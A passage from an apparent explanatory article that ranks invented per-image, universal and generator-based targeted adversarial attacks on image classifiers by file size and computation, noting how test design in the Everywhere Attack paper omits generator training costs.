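The 18.8-kilobyte figure holds only if the universal perturbation still reaches 60% after every value is set to plus or minus the budget. The next table ranks the same invented attacks for four uses.

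| Use | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest file, one label | Universal: 18.8 KB | One-label generator: 31.3 MB | 1,000-label generator: 34.2 MB | Per-image: 102 MB |
| Least computation, one image | Per-image: 0.82 | Universal: 820 | One-label generator: 8,872 | 1,000-label generator: 44,360 |
| Least computation, a million images, one label | Universal: 820 | One-label generator: 35,712 | 1,000-label generator: 71,200 | Per-image: 820,000 |
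| Least computation, 1,000 labels with 1,000 images each | 1,000-label generator: 71,200 | Per-image: 820,000 | Universal: 820,000 (tied) | One-label generators: 8.9 million |

Requiring a success rate of at least 75% changes the ranking again. It rules out the universal perturbation and makes the one-label generator the best choice for a million images with one label. For many labels, the 1,000-label generator needs less computation than the per-image attack only after about 56,000 attacks in total.

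A test on only a few labels can therefore leave out much of the training and storage that generators need. *Everywhere Attack* compared its pixel-optimised method with TTP on ten target labels, using generators that TTP's developers had already trained, because training one for every label and surrogate would have taken too much computation. In the invented example, one-label generators for all 1,000 labels would take 31.3 gigabytes, compared with 34.2 megabytes for the shared generator and 18.8 megabytes for the universal sign patterns.
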